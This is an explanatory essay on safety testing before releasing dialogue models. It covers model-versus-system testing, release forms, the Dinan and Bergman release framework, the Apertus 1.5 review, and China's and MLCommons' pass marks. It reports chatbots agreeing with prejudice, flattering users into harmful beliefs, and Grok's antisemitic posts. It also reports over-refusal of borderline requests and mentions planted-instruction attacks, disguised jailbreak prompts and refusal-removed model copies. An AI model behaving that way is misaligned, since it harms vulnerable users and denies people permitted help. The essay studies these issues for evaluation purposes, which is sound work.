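# Safety assurances before releasing a dialogue model for research or as a product

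## Dialogue models, forms of release and what can go wrong

A dialogue model is a language model trained to hold a conversation. Its developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of text, so that it learns to continue a passage plausibly, and then on example conversations and human ratings, so that it answers the user instead of continuing their text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Many older chatbots used rules and stock phrases written by programmers, which their owners could review in full before release. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) calls the newer models "end-to-end" because they learn a hidden mapping from the user's input to the reply, with no readable step in between. These models generate their replies during the conversation, so the developer cannot check them in advance.

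Before the public can talk to a dialogue model, somebody has to decide what to test, what to record and what results would be good enough. Assurance is evidence, given before release, that a model is safe enough for a stated use and audience. Official definitions are a little wider. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* uses the word for ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended. Both definitions refer to a "system", where people casually say "model", and the difference is important.

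### The model and the system around it

A dialogue model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. People use it through a system, which consists of one or more models plus everything the operator has built around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

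Six parts of a dialogue system matter most for safety. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Memory carries details from one conversation into later ones, and tools let the model search the web, run code or send an email. Age checks control who can use the system. Monitoring lets staff notice and respond to problems while the system is running.

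If any of these changes, the same model can pass a test it failed before, or fail one it passed. A filter, for example, can help a model pass. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, reviewed by Dinan and colleagues, the most successful way to make a chatbot less offensive was to add a classifier. When the classifier detected something offensive from either the user or the chatbot, the system sent a stock reply. A tester who would have failed the model alone might well have passed the whole system.

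Memory, by contrast, can make a dialogue system less safe. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) ran one model twice on each prompt with identical settings, once with stored memories and once without. It counted a "memory-induced violation" only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and text matching indicated that the unsafe content could only have come from the memory. These are cases where the same model is safe in one system and unsafe in another.

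The best-known public case involved a system prompt. On the evening of 7 July 2025, xAI updated some code upstream of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the team's finding that the update caused the change in behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, which led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts around it, and not the underlying language model. The company had an obvious interest in blaming the prompt rather than the model, its main asset, and a model that makes Nazi references when told to match the tone of other posts arguably has a fault of its own. But if xAI's account is even roughly right, any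 tests it had run under the old prompt were a poor guide to the product's behaviour after the update.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular "harness" (the control layer around it) in a particular environment. Casper and colleagues say a test report should therefore record the system version, the environment, the method of drawing out behaviour and the criteria for success. These details can all affect a score, so the model's name alone is not enough to interpret it.

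### Forms of release

The form of release determines how much of the system goes out along with the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The table below uses a slightly different list, ordered roughly by how many people are likely to talk to the model. An API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send requests to the model.

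| Form of release | Who can use it | Can the developer monitor use? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper without weights | The developer's own staff; others only read about it | Yes | There is no public access to withdraw, though others may rebuild the model from the description |
| Weights on request | Approved researchers, and anyone to whom they pass the files | Hardly | Future access only; copies already sent remain |
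| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No | No |
| Limited demo | Invited testers, or visitors to a web page | Yes | Yes, at once |
| "Research preview" | Often anyone who signs up | Yes | Yes |
| API | Programmers and, through their products, their customers | Partly: requests are visible, the finished product may not be | Yes, by cutting off access |
| Mass consumer product | The general public, including children and people in distress | Yes | Yes, though users may have come to depend on it |

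The position of open weights in the table is debatable, since a product built on them can reach millions. The table does show that a developer keeps the most control over the forms of release with the largest audiences, because in those the model never leaves the developer's servers. Toby Shevlane calls this structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as providing capabilities through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access.

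Released weights are hard to withdraw because people can copy them. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Partnership on AI notes in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that the original developer cannot decommission the systems that others build on released weights. Solaiman considers restricting downloads to approved people a useful obstacle but an unreliable technical mechanism, because researchers share things with one another. She cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer had opened a hosted version.

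Someone who downloads open weights is not obliged to run the model within any particular system. The developer's monitoring and age checks do not come with the weights, and further training can undo the model's refusals. Of all the forms of release, testing the model on its own therefore comes closest to testing what is released with open weights, but the test no longer covers the model once someone alters those weights.

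*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes between whether a component has been released and whether people have the resources and skill to use it. An open model may be too large to run on most home computers, while a free chat page requires no skill.

The label "research" can describe a developer's purpose for a release without limiting who can use the model. Partnership on AI describes a research release as a restricted release that demonstrates a concept or technique, and one sign of it is that any commercial use would need significant further work. But when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a research preview in November 2022, anyone could sign up.

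### Harms in conversation

Microsoft had the same problem six years earlier. On 23 March 2016, its research arm and its Bing search unit launched Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. The next day, Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that Tay had begun posting racist and sexist messages in response to users' questions, including a claim that the Holocaust never happened. Microsoft shut Tay down, and by that Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for what Vanian (2016) described in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* as a research project that went awry.

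Dinan and colleagues identify three conversational harms. In the first, the instigator or Tay effect, named after Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the system itself produces harmful content. What counts as harmful depends partly on who is listening. Their other example is a chatbot that read out a news story declaring Santa Claus "definitely dead", which is a problem only if a child hears it.

A dialogue model shows the yea-sayer effect when it agrees with harmful content from the user. This is also called the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s program that turned people's own words back on them. When researchers told Microsoft's bot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(". A reply such as "I agree with you!" is offensive only in light of the message before it, so a test that scores each reply on its own will miss this harm.

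The third problem is the impostor effect, in which a system gives unsafe advice in a critical situation. A participant in one study told Apple's assistant Siri that they were taking the opioid OxyContin for back pain and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until ten. The researchers rated the potential harm as death, although the exchange contained no rude language.

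Filtering the training data helps mainly with the instigator effect. Dinan and colleagues cite a model trained on filtered data that produced less offensive language of its own but still responded badly to abuse. Agreement and bad advice are harder to prevent because the system has to recognise the kind of situation it is in.

Other harms have become prominent since 2021, and some of them grew out of these three. One is emotional reliance. Dinan and colleagues had already described a hypothetical companion bot so patient and constantly available that its users lose the motivation to deal with people. Companion apps now have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of them show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. This does not prove that the apps caused these patterns, since lonely people may also be the ones who seek them out.

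Reinforced delusion looks like the yea-sayer effect continuing over weeks, though each reply may look kind on its own. The underlying tendency is sycophancy, which means flattering or validating users even when that involves telling them something false or harmful. Casper and colleagues write that language models have been involved in suicides and other incidents among vulnerable people, and that the models sometimes confirmed harmful beliefs and supported harmful plans.

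When someone misuses a dialogue model for serious crime, the model does what they ask and someone else is harmed. The same document cites a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025 that used an Anthropic model, a steep rise in AI-generated sexual abuse material, and developers whose tests no longer rule out a high risk that their models could help with biological weapons. A developer checking for this kind of misuse has to measure what the model can do as well as how it talks.

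Giving a dialogue model tools means it can take harmful actions as well as give harmful answers. *Boiling the Frog* describes an older kind of test in which the environment is inert and the model's answer is the final outcome. A model with tools can delete files or change permissions, and the damage remains after the conversation ends. It can also follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, which it reads while doing a legitimate task.

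### What a test can show

Developers look for these harms mainly through evaluations and red teaming. An evaluation is a repeatable test that gives a model fixed inputs and scores its answers. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make the model behave badly before others do. Red teamers adapt as they go, so they find problems that a fixed list of inputs would miss, but their results are harder to compare between models.

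Either way, a grader has to judge the answers. The grader can be a person, a classifier or another language model, and the choice affects the score. The automated grader in *Remembering More, Risking More* matched human judgments on about 91 percent of 855 pairs. That is respectable, but disagreement on one pair in eleven makes a gap of a point or two between models hard to interpret. Under the checklist in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), developers should therefore state whether a human, a model or both did the grading, and which model was used.

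The usual headline figure is the violation rate, the share of answers that break a stated rule, but it can mislead. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's published summary of its Claude 2 model. For four of 328 test prompts, the model gave at least one response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the summary does not give the number of harmful ones, so users cannot tell how often a response is harmful.

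A model can also reach a violation rate of zero by declining every request, so evaluators measure false refusals alongside violations. A false refusal occurs when a model declines a request it should have answered, such as a question about how to kill a stalled computer process. XSTest, a widely used test, includes 250 safe prompts to check for false refusals.

Dinan and colleagues compare their own safety checks to software unit tests, which can reveal particular errors but cannot prove that there are none. One reason is that a model that sometimes fails can still pass a limited number of prompts by chance. If it fails on a fraction p of prompts, and the prompts are independent, its chance of passing all n prompts in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a perfect result. Kaur calculates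 that a model that gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, could still have a true failure rate as high as about one in 174. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would have a 59 percent chance of passing all 520.

These figures overstate what the test shows, because they assume that users will send the same sort of prompts as the testers did, which they won't. A model may have learned to refuse a particular wording rather than the request behind it, and clean answers to that wording, however many, are no evidence of how it will respond to another. A clean result is still useful evidence against common faults. Kaur calculates that if a model misbehaved on one prompt in a hundred, 299 independent prompts would be enough to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5 percent. If it misbehaved on one in ten thousand, the same standard would require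 nearly 30,000.

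## The view that researchers should judge each release case by case

If a clean test result cannot prove that a model is safe, someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for a given model and its users. Dinan and colleagues want the researchers who built the model to decide this separately for each release, using a framework that sets no passing score. *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) revised the framework a year later. The two papers have the same seven authors, of whom three worked at Facebook (now Meta) and most of the others at universities. They were writing for people like themselves, who had a new dialogue model and no settled norms for releasing it.

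### Why the framework has no pass mark

Both papers build on value-sensitive design, an approach in which designers work out whose values a technology affects, study those people, and check whether the technology helps or hinders them. A value here is "what a person or group of people consider important in life", which includes privacy and company. Values can conflict, as they do in the papers' running example of an imaginary companion bot for lonely people. Recording users' intimate conversations would help the developer build a better companion but reduce their privacy. And if the bot comforted millions of people but harmed a handful, someone who adds up total benefit might release it while someone who puts individual rights first might not, even if they agreed on every test result.

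Harms are also hard to foresee. Researchers do not know who will use a model or how widely, and the effects of research may take years or decades to appear. Values change, sometimes quickly. Dinan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that recommends going out to meet your friends. This advice was sensible and would have passed any test written in 2019, but following it during the Covid-19 pandemic would have broken the law in most countries.

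For these reasons the authors want to move away from defining safety as the absence of risk. They prefer resilience, meaning the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats and changes in values. In practice this favours models that developers can adjust quickly, tests that developers keep questioning, and good channels for complaints. The aim is reasonable, but it depends on being able to change a model after release, which is much easier with some forms of release than others.

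Dinan and colleagues say their framework is not prescriptive, and that it should not block beneficial research "except in extreme circumstances". They let readers decide what counts as extreme. They take this position partly because withholding a model also has drawbacks. In 2020 Google's researchers cited safety challenges when they declined to open a public demo of their chatbot Meena. They also withheld the weights, which made it hard for others to reproduce their experiments.

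Researchers who judge each release case by case can still set numerical limits. Bergman and colleagues describe "value dams", which exclude any option that even a small fraction of people strongly oppose, and give thresholds on particular features as an example. A team could decide not to open a demo to teenagers if the model ever encourages self-harm in testing. That limit would apply only to that model and audience, and another team might reasonably set a different one.

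### Eight elements, worked through two releases

The framework has eight elements: intended use, audience, envisioned impact, impact investigation, wider viewpoints, policies, transparency and feedback. The authors apply them to two imaginary releases by the same team. The team has trained a model with several billion parameters, mainly on English conversations from the internet, and has published a peer-reviewed paper about it. It wants to release the weights so that other academics can reproduce the work and build on it. It also wants to run a small web demo to give non-experts a sense of what the model can and cannot do.

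**Intended use.** The team writes down what each release is for and what else people might do with it. With open weights, the main worry is that someone will build a product on a model that wasn't prepared for that use. The demo might be for collecting conversations for research, with consent, or just for informing the public. The team also has to ask whether the purpose requires releasing the model in this form. This may be the most useful question in the framework, because the answer can lead the team to release less. For instance, showing the public a model's limits does not require releasing the weights.

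A team releasing a model can cap the number of people who use its demo, but it can hardly estimate how many will use the weights. In 2021 the authors expected users of open weights to be mostly people with a working knowledge of machine learning, and demo visitors to understand the technology less well. The first expectation has held up poorly. Apertus is a family of open models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. By the next day a Swiss web firm had put it into a public chatbot, according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*, and the chatbot's users needed no technical knowledge. Apertus models passed four million downloads in their first year, as Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*,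 but nobody can say how many users that represents.

**Envisioned impact.** Before testing anything, the team imagines what could go right and wrong. It looks at what happened after similar releases and asks how a science fiction author would turn the research into a dystopian story. The authors warn against basing the release decision on imagined harms alone, since the benefits count too.

The next step is impact investigation, in which the team uses automatic tools or human raters to estimate, as far as it can, how often the model misbehaves and in what circumstances. For the demo, it can also run a trial with a small group that resembles the intended visitors. It can't run a similar trial for open weights, because it doesn't know who the users will be or what they will build.

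The paper recommends involving people outside the team at every stage. For the open weights, it suggests researchers elsewhere and advocacy groups, and for the demo, trial users and expert representatives of social groups. A team's own sense of danger may be unreliable because, in surveys the paper cites, white men tended to rate the same risks lower than women and non-white men did. A team made up largely of white men may therefore think a model safer than many of its users would.

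The team can release the weights under a restrictive licence, or only on request, which means somebody has to read and judge every application. It can also release several versions in stages, leaving the one with the greatest expected impact until last. For the demo, it can require a password, set a minimum age, limit the number of visitors, and close the page if a new harm appears.

Transparency requires different documents for the two releases. The open weights should come with a model card, a format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It lists the model's developers, intended uses, out-of-scope uses, training and test data, performance and limitations. Dinan and colleagues suggest adding the results of any investigation into harms and benefits. The imaginary team's card would therefore say that the model learned mostly from English internet conversations, that it is meant for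 research and not for customer service, and that nobody had tested its medical advice. It would also report how often the model gave offensive answers and according to which grader. Another developer needs this much detail to judge whether the model suits a new purpose.

Demo visitors are unlikely to read exhaustive documentation, and Dinan and colleagues worry that it leads people to skip the part that matters. They cite research which found that privacy notices of intermediate length informed people best. They propose a short notice that states the institution responsible, the purpose of the demo, the possible harms, the steps taken to limit them, and how to report a problem. The notice must also make clear that the visitor is talking to a machine, because a chatbot's human-like manner can obscure this and people can't consent to a conversation they have misunderstood.

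**Feedback.** Users of the weights can report faults on a public issues page that the team monitors, and demo visitors can report them in the chat window. The team may respond to either kind of report with an improved model. On the demo page, the new model replaces the old one for everybody, but people who have built on the released weights may never learn of the fault. Resilience is therefore hardest to achieve with open weights, the release that the authors chose as their first case.

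None of the eight elements includes a condition that would stop a release. A team could work carefully through all of them, find that its model behaves badly, describe this accurately in the model card and release the model anyway.

### What the automated tests could and could not show

Dinan and colleagues also published a set of tests to help with the impact investigation. They tried the tests on five systems: two sizes of Facebook's BlenderBot, DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 that they adapted for conversation, and Kuki, a chatbot that runs largely on hand-written rules. These systems are now only of historical interest, but the team's difficulties with grading are still instructive.

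One test looked for offensive answers in four settings, with 180 inputs in each: polite small talk, posts from Twitter, hostile messages, and conversations in which paid workers had tried to goad a bot into misbehaving. Three automatic graders checked every answer: a list of offensive words, a classifier trained on dialogue, and Perspective, an online service that scores text for toxicity. The table gives the percentage of answers that at least one grader flagged.

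| System | Polite small talk | Twitter posts | Hostile messages | Deliberate goading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 90 million parameters | 1.11 | 16.67 | 18.89 | 19.44 |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion parameters | 2.78 | 15.00 | 28.33 | 23.33 |
| DialoGPT | 8.89 | 13.33 | 44.44 | 19.44 |
| GPT-2 | 12.78 | 11.11 | 40.56 | 36.11 |
| Kuki | 6.11 | 9.44 | 26.67 | 9.44 |

On safe inputs, the rates ran from 1.11 to 12.78 percent, or from 2 to 23 answers out of 180. On hostile inputs, they ran from 18.89 to 44.44 percent. Surprisingly, four of the five systems had lower rates under deliberate goading than under plain hostility. Dinan and colleagues suggest that the goading was subtler, so either the models or the graders may not have understood it. If the graders didn't, some of those lower rates reflect missed offences rather than better behaviour.

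The graders rarely agreed because they were measuring different things. Of DialoGPT's answers to hostile messages, 44.44 percent were flagged by at least one grader, but none were flagged by all three. The word list catches only the words on it, so it misses cruel answers that use none of them. The classifier had learned to recognise remarks that are not OK in a friendly conversation with a stranger met online, which covers much more than toxicity. It flagged a BlenderBot answer about preferring whiskey to wine, possibly because the stranger might be under age.

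The graders' disagreement matters more because none of them is reliable. The authors checked all three on 500 human-labelled remarks. Their percentages imply that 217 of these were unsafe. The word list caught 15 of the unsafe remarks with one false alarm, Perspective caught 75 with 16, and the classifier caught 107 with 45. Even the classifier missed about half of them, so a raw rate of unsafe remarks from any of the graders needs correcting for grader error before anyone treats it as the model's true rate.

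A separate test measured how often models agreed with prejudiced statements. It paired groups of people with insulting adjectives to make 170 combinations, and put each to the model in three wordings ("X are Y", "X are usually Y" and "I think X are Y"), for 510 statements. Three methods were used to detect agreement, based on whether the reply sounded positive, whether it lacked a negation such as "don't", and whether a classifier that could see the original statement found the reply offensive. For DialoGPT, these methods gave agreement rates of 76, 4 and 72 percent respectively. The second figure was so low because the method counted any "don't" as disagreement, and more than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted", a phrase typical of the forum Reddit, and then endorsed the insult.

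Small changes of wording often changed the verdict as well, so a team that tried only one wording could have drawn almost any conclusion. When the larger BlenderBot read that women are usually foolish, it replied "I know, right?" When the statement began "I think women are foolish", it disagreed. The models replied to the exact wording, with no stable opinion behind the reply, and the graders reacted to the surface of that reply. For the smaller BlenderBot, the positive-tone check gave the same verdict on all three wordings for only 29 percent of the pairs. Three unrelated verdicts would have matched about 26 percent of the time by chance, since the check judged 43 percent of that model's replies positive overall.

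Even perfect detection of agreement would not have been enough. Three of the authors labelled 75 exchanges by hand and mostly agreed on which replies endorsed the insult, but all three thought endorsement was a poor guide to whether a reply was appropriate. For example, "I'm not sure what you mean by that" is a poor answer to a slur even though it doesn't endorse it. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) reached a similar position from its own benchmark of early chatbots, which focused especially on replies that are unsafe only in context.

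The tests did not cover dangerous advice, the harm that researchers had rated as potentially fatal. Dinan and colleagues knew of no open tool for detecting medical questions, emergencies or suicidal intentions in conversations with a bot, and they urged others to build one.

Human raters were supposed to fill some of the gaps. In these tests, a model responds to 180 fixed conversations, and paid online workers read each response in context and judge whether it would be acceptable to send to a friendly stranger. One version uses conversations with people who are trying to provoke the bot, and another uses ordinary toxic comments from Wikipedia. Because the raters see the context, they can catch replies such as "I agree" that look harmless on their own. But slight changes to the instructions or screen layout can shift the results considerably, so the paper recommends keeping the set-up fixed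 and comparing a new model with earlier ones. The raters may also have little in common with the people who will use the model.

The paper recommends treating all these tests as a first pass and reading the logs as well as the scores. The DialoGPT result supports this advice, since only someone reading the replies would have noticed the phrase about downvoting. But measurements this poor also make case-by-case judgement harder, because researchers need reliable evidence to base it on.

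### A release review in 2026

The review of Apertus 1.5 applied this kind of judgement with more people and better methods. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a manual evaluation of every release candidate. The project's safety and security lead then recommended for or against release, with the full evaluation report attached. The team also ran standard safety benchmarks, but did not add up the scores and compare the total with a pass mark. Its principle was that a single risk could block the release if it was both likely and serious.

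The reviewers worked in English, German, French and Italian, and also in Serbian because it has less training data and a different alphabet. They held long conversations over several sessions, playing a malicious user who pretended to have innocent reasons for asking. They also tested "abliterated" copies of the model, with the internal pattern that produces refusals removed, to learn what the model could do for someone who had disabled its safety training.

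Three outside bodies had early access to the models. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, examined how useful the models were for hacking. Spiez Laboratory, a federal institute, was to assess chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus was to assess the overall risk.

| What the reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Help with making weapons of mass harm at home | Realistic-looking recipes once refusals were gone, but none sufficient on its own or more informative than the web |
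| Military and other dual-use knowledge | Nothing useful, even without refusals |
| Propaganda in less widely used languages | No text that escaped common free detectors of AI writing |
| Help with sexual abuse, including of children | Marked improvement on Apertus 1.0; refusals in line with similar open models |
| Help with hacking | Limited, and well below other common open models |
| Obedience to instructions hidden in images | None observed |
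| Disinformation and bias on disputed territories | Minimal |
| Harmful health advice | Consistent warnings to the user, except in Serbian |
| False claims about private individuals | Mostly refusals or disclaimers; near-universal rejection of an invented lawsuit, except in Serbian |

The weapons review assumed a moderately skilled person working at home and left out biological and nuclear weapons because of the equipment and materials they require. Xu and colleagues consider tests for those weapons important for the most capable models but not a primary concern for a model of this size.

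The Serbian results are more troubling. The team found that its model handled dangerous health claims worse in Serbian than in the other four languages it tested, but released it anyway, arguing that Apertus was still an improvement on other commonly used open models. This is partly reasonable, since withholding Apertus would have left Serbian speakers with those other models. But if every developer adopts this relative standard, the weakest popular model will determine how safe all their models have to be.

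The benchmark results show even more clearly how much the release depended on judgement. The smaller Apertus model complied with only 1.3 percent of plainly harmful requests, but with 31.5 percent of those disguised to get around its training. Its overall compliance rate was 26.5 percent and the larger model's was 29.1 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for Qwen3.5, a Chinese open model of similar size to the smaller Apertus. A fixed limit of, say, 10 percent would have blocked the release of both Apertus models. The team argues that the main protection against serious misuse is the models' limited ability, not their refusals. If a model can't give useful help with hacking, its failure to refuse does little harm. That argument is sound for weapons and hacking, where the reviewers had checked what the models could do without refusals, but it doesn't apply to a user in distress, because a model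 needs no special ability to give bad advice.

The review was also thinnest here. The team tested the model by hand on suicide and self-harm but withheld the results because it could not be sure the tests measured what they were meant to. It did not finish adding INTIMA, a benchmark of emotional attachment to chatbots, in time for the release, and it did not specifically test legal, financial or electoral advice. The team deserves credit for disclosing these gaps, but "in time" suggests that the timetable had some influence on what counted as enough evidence.

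The models also became very cautious. The smaller one refused 81.5 percent of a set of borderline requests after the final stages of training, up from 3.6 percent at an earlier stage. Some of those requests deserved a refusal, so 81.5 percent is not the rate of false refusals, but the team lists over-caution among the models' known faults.

Feedback, the last element of the 2021 framework, has worked fairly well for Apertus. Users of version 1.0 reported that the model broke down in long conversations, especially when they switched languages. No benchmark had measured this, so the team built an automatic check for it. Ibrahim (2025) publicly reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that the first Apertus also reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems. The researchers now also receive voluntary feedback from users through Lumo, the Swiss company Proton's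 AI assistant, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

The team has much weaker control over who uses the model. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the weights, and accepting it also gives the team a way to send them updates. Dinan and colleagues had a different kind of release on request in mind, where somebody reads each application. The page for *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only conversion of the smaller model, copies the original's licence step and grants access automatically and immediately.

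### When the authors are the judges

The obvious objection to judging case by case is that the people who judge the model also want to release it. They have put months or years into it, and if they withhold it, they lose a publication or a launch. Dinan and colleagues partly accept this, and tell practitioners to watch for biases in their own thinking as well as in the people they survey. But a warning is a weak remedy for a conflict of interest, and the outsiders they recommend consulting cannot stop a release.

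Apertus had better safeguards than most, but the difficulty remains. The project's own safety lead wrote the recommendation, and its safety team decided that Orange Cyberdefense's findings were not serious enough to block the release. The published report records that Spiez Laboratory had early access but includes no separate findings from it. The team offers the full review on request but has kept its manual test criteria private because they could help malicious users. Its reason for secrecy is defensible, but most readers have to take the judgement on trust.

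Supporters of case-by-case judgment reply that small groups have no better option. Dinan and colleagues note that methods for measuring and reducing a harm may not exist yet, or may be impractical for a small laboratory. Requiring outside approval for every research model would presumably lead some groups to stop publishing and others to ignore the rule. One smaller developer, the Indian company Gnani.AI, whose report lists a core team of six, evaluated the safety of its open model with two automated benchmarks (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*). On one of them, which covers 12 Indian languages, the model scored 86.5 percent overall but only 70 percent on gender and caste discrimination. The safety evaluation does not explain why the company apparently considered 70 percent acceptable. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues state that such scores do not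 guarantee safety in use, and advise anyone deploying the model to add tests, moderation, logging and human support.

The reply is a good argument against requiring every small group to obtain independent review before release, as some people would, but it doesn't justify leaving the judgement unexplained. Even a team of six can write down, before testing, which results would stop the release and who will decide, and then publish its reasons. Bergman and colleagues' value dams already allowed for such limits, and a team that sets one gives up only some freedom to change its mind later. The Apertus team explained its decision on Serbian health advice, which is more than most developers do. But it published no limit for that risk, so an outsider cannot tell how bad the advice would have had to be to stop the release.

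## The view that every model should pass fixed numerical tests

People who favour fixed numerical tests would have required the Apertus team to decide, before testing, how much bad health advice in Serbian would stop the release. In its pure form, their view is that every developer should run the same tests, against pass marks set beforehand, and hold back any model that falls short.

Much of the case for fixed numerical tests rests on how people behave. A team that wants to release its model can find reasons to accept a disappointing result, but this is harder once it has published the score it needs. Numbers also let auditors repeat the count and customers compare two models on the same test, and regulators can enforce "90 percent" more easily than "adequate". A test can do all this without measuring safety perfectly. Few people want to abolish driving tests, even though they are only a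 rough guide to how somebody will drive.

### China's pass marks

The fullest example is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, usually called GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services offered to the public through a chat page or an API. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which also have to pass the test.

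The developer first builds banks of test questions in every language the service supports. An evaluator then tests the model on questions drawn at random from the banks.

| What the evaluator checks | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content, judged by people | 2,000 questions on 31 types of risk | 1,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Acceptable content, judged by software | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
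| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5 percent |

A model has to reach all four marks. The 90 percent mark is in the body of the standard, while the two refusal marks come from an appendix of reference methods. Developers have to update the banks at least once a month and have a procedure for reassessing a model after an important update.

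The 90 percent mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a developer can't make a bad model pass by adding a classifier. Excluding filters is a sensible precaution if they sometimes fail, but it also means that the mark shows little about the system people will use.

Of the 31 risks, eight are violations of "socialist core values". Several are plainly political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and undermining national unity. The eight also include terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which most countries would also want to test for. Nine more risks are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights, including health, reputation and privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for services with stricter requirements,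 such as medical information and counselling.

Politics also affects the bank of questions that a model should answer, which has to include at least 20 questions each on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A model has to discuss Chinese politics acceptably to pass, so a developer can't simply train it to avoid the subject.

The samples are large enough for pass marks this lenient. If the questions are independent draws, a model that gives unacceptable answers to 12 percent of them has only about a 3 percent chance of reaching 90 percent on a sample of 1,000. A model that wrongly refuses 8 percent of ordinary questions has a similar chance of staying within the 5 percent limit on a sample of 300. But the 90 percent mark itself allows a model to pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. Ordinary users would presumably see a much lower rate, because most don't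 ask about the 31 risks.

### Grades from MLCommons

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives chatbots grades instead of a pass mark. The first version tests a chatbot with single English prompts on 12 hazards, including self-harm, weapons of mass harm and unqualified medical advice. Other models then flag the answers that break the rules. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons wanted grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand". The table below gives the scale and the first results for 2024 models, from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

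| Grade | Violating answers | Systems with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1 percent of all answers | None |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference | 4, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 8, including GPT-4o |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 2, including Mistral Large |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | 1, OLMo 7B |

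The reference is a composite of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so only "Excellent" corresponds to a fixed rate of bad answers. "Good" means about as safe as the best small open models of the time, however safe those were. The Apertus team similarly argued that its model was better than other common open models, although the best small models are a more demanding comparison than the popular ones. MLCommons acknowledges that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk.

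AILuminate also differs from the Chinese standard in testing systems rather than models. Mistral Large scored Fair alone and Good with a filter on its output, an improvement that would not have counted under the 90 percent rule. AILuminate's grades do not set a release threshold, because MLCommons leaves it to others to decide which grade is good enough.

### xAI's limits, and what happened to them

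For a while, xAI was the large American developer most willing to state its limits as numbers. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* gave it 75 percent for defining its risk tolerance at least partly in figures. OpenAI received 10 percent, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta received 0.

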